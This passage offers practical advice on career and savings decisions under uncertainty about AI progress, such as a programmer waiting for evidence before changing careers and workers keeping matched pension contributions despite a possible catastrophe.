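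Waiting is valuable because the evidence will improve quickly. By the end of 2027, the programmer will know whether Anthropic's prediction failed, whether AI progress kept accelerating, and whether employers had started to hire fewer programmers. An evening course or a larger emergency fund would make a later move easier while the programmer keeps the current salary. SmarterArticles cites a survey in which more than 60% of white-collar workers said they would consider a skilled trade for stability. Most of them could try a trade part-time before resigning.

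Even a 50% chance of catastrophe doesn't justify living as if it were certain. If an employer matches pension contributions in full, each dollar a worker pays in becomes two, which offsets a 50% chance that the money will be useless, even before it earns any return. The same worker might still reasonably take a long-planned trip in 2027 instead of 2032, because they would lose little by going early if the catastrophe didn't happen. Dropping out of medical school on the same forecast would be much riskier, since the student might not get the place back.
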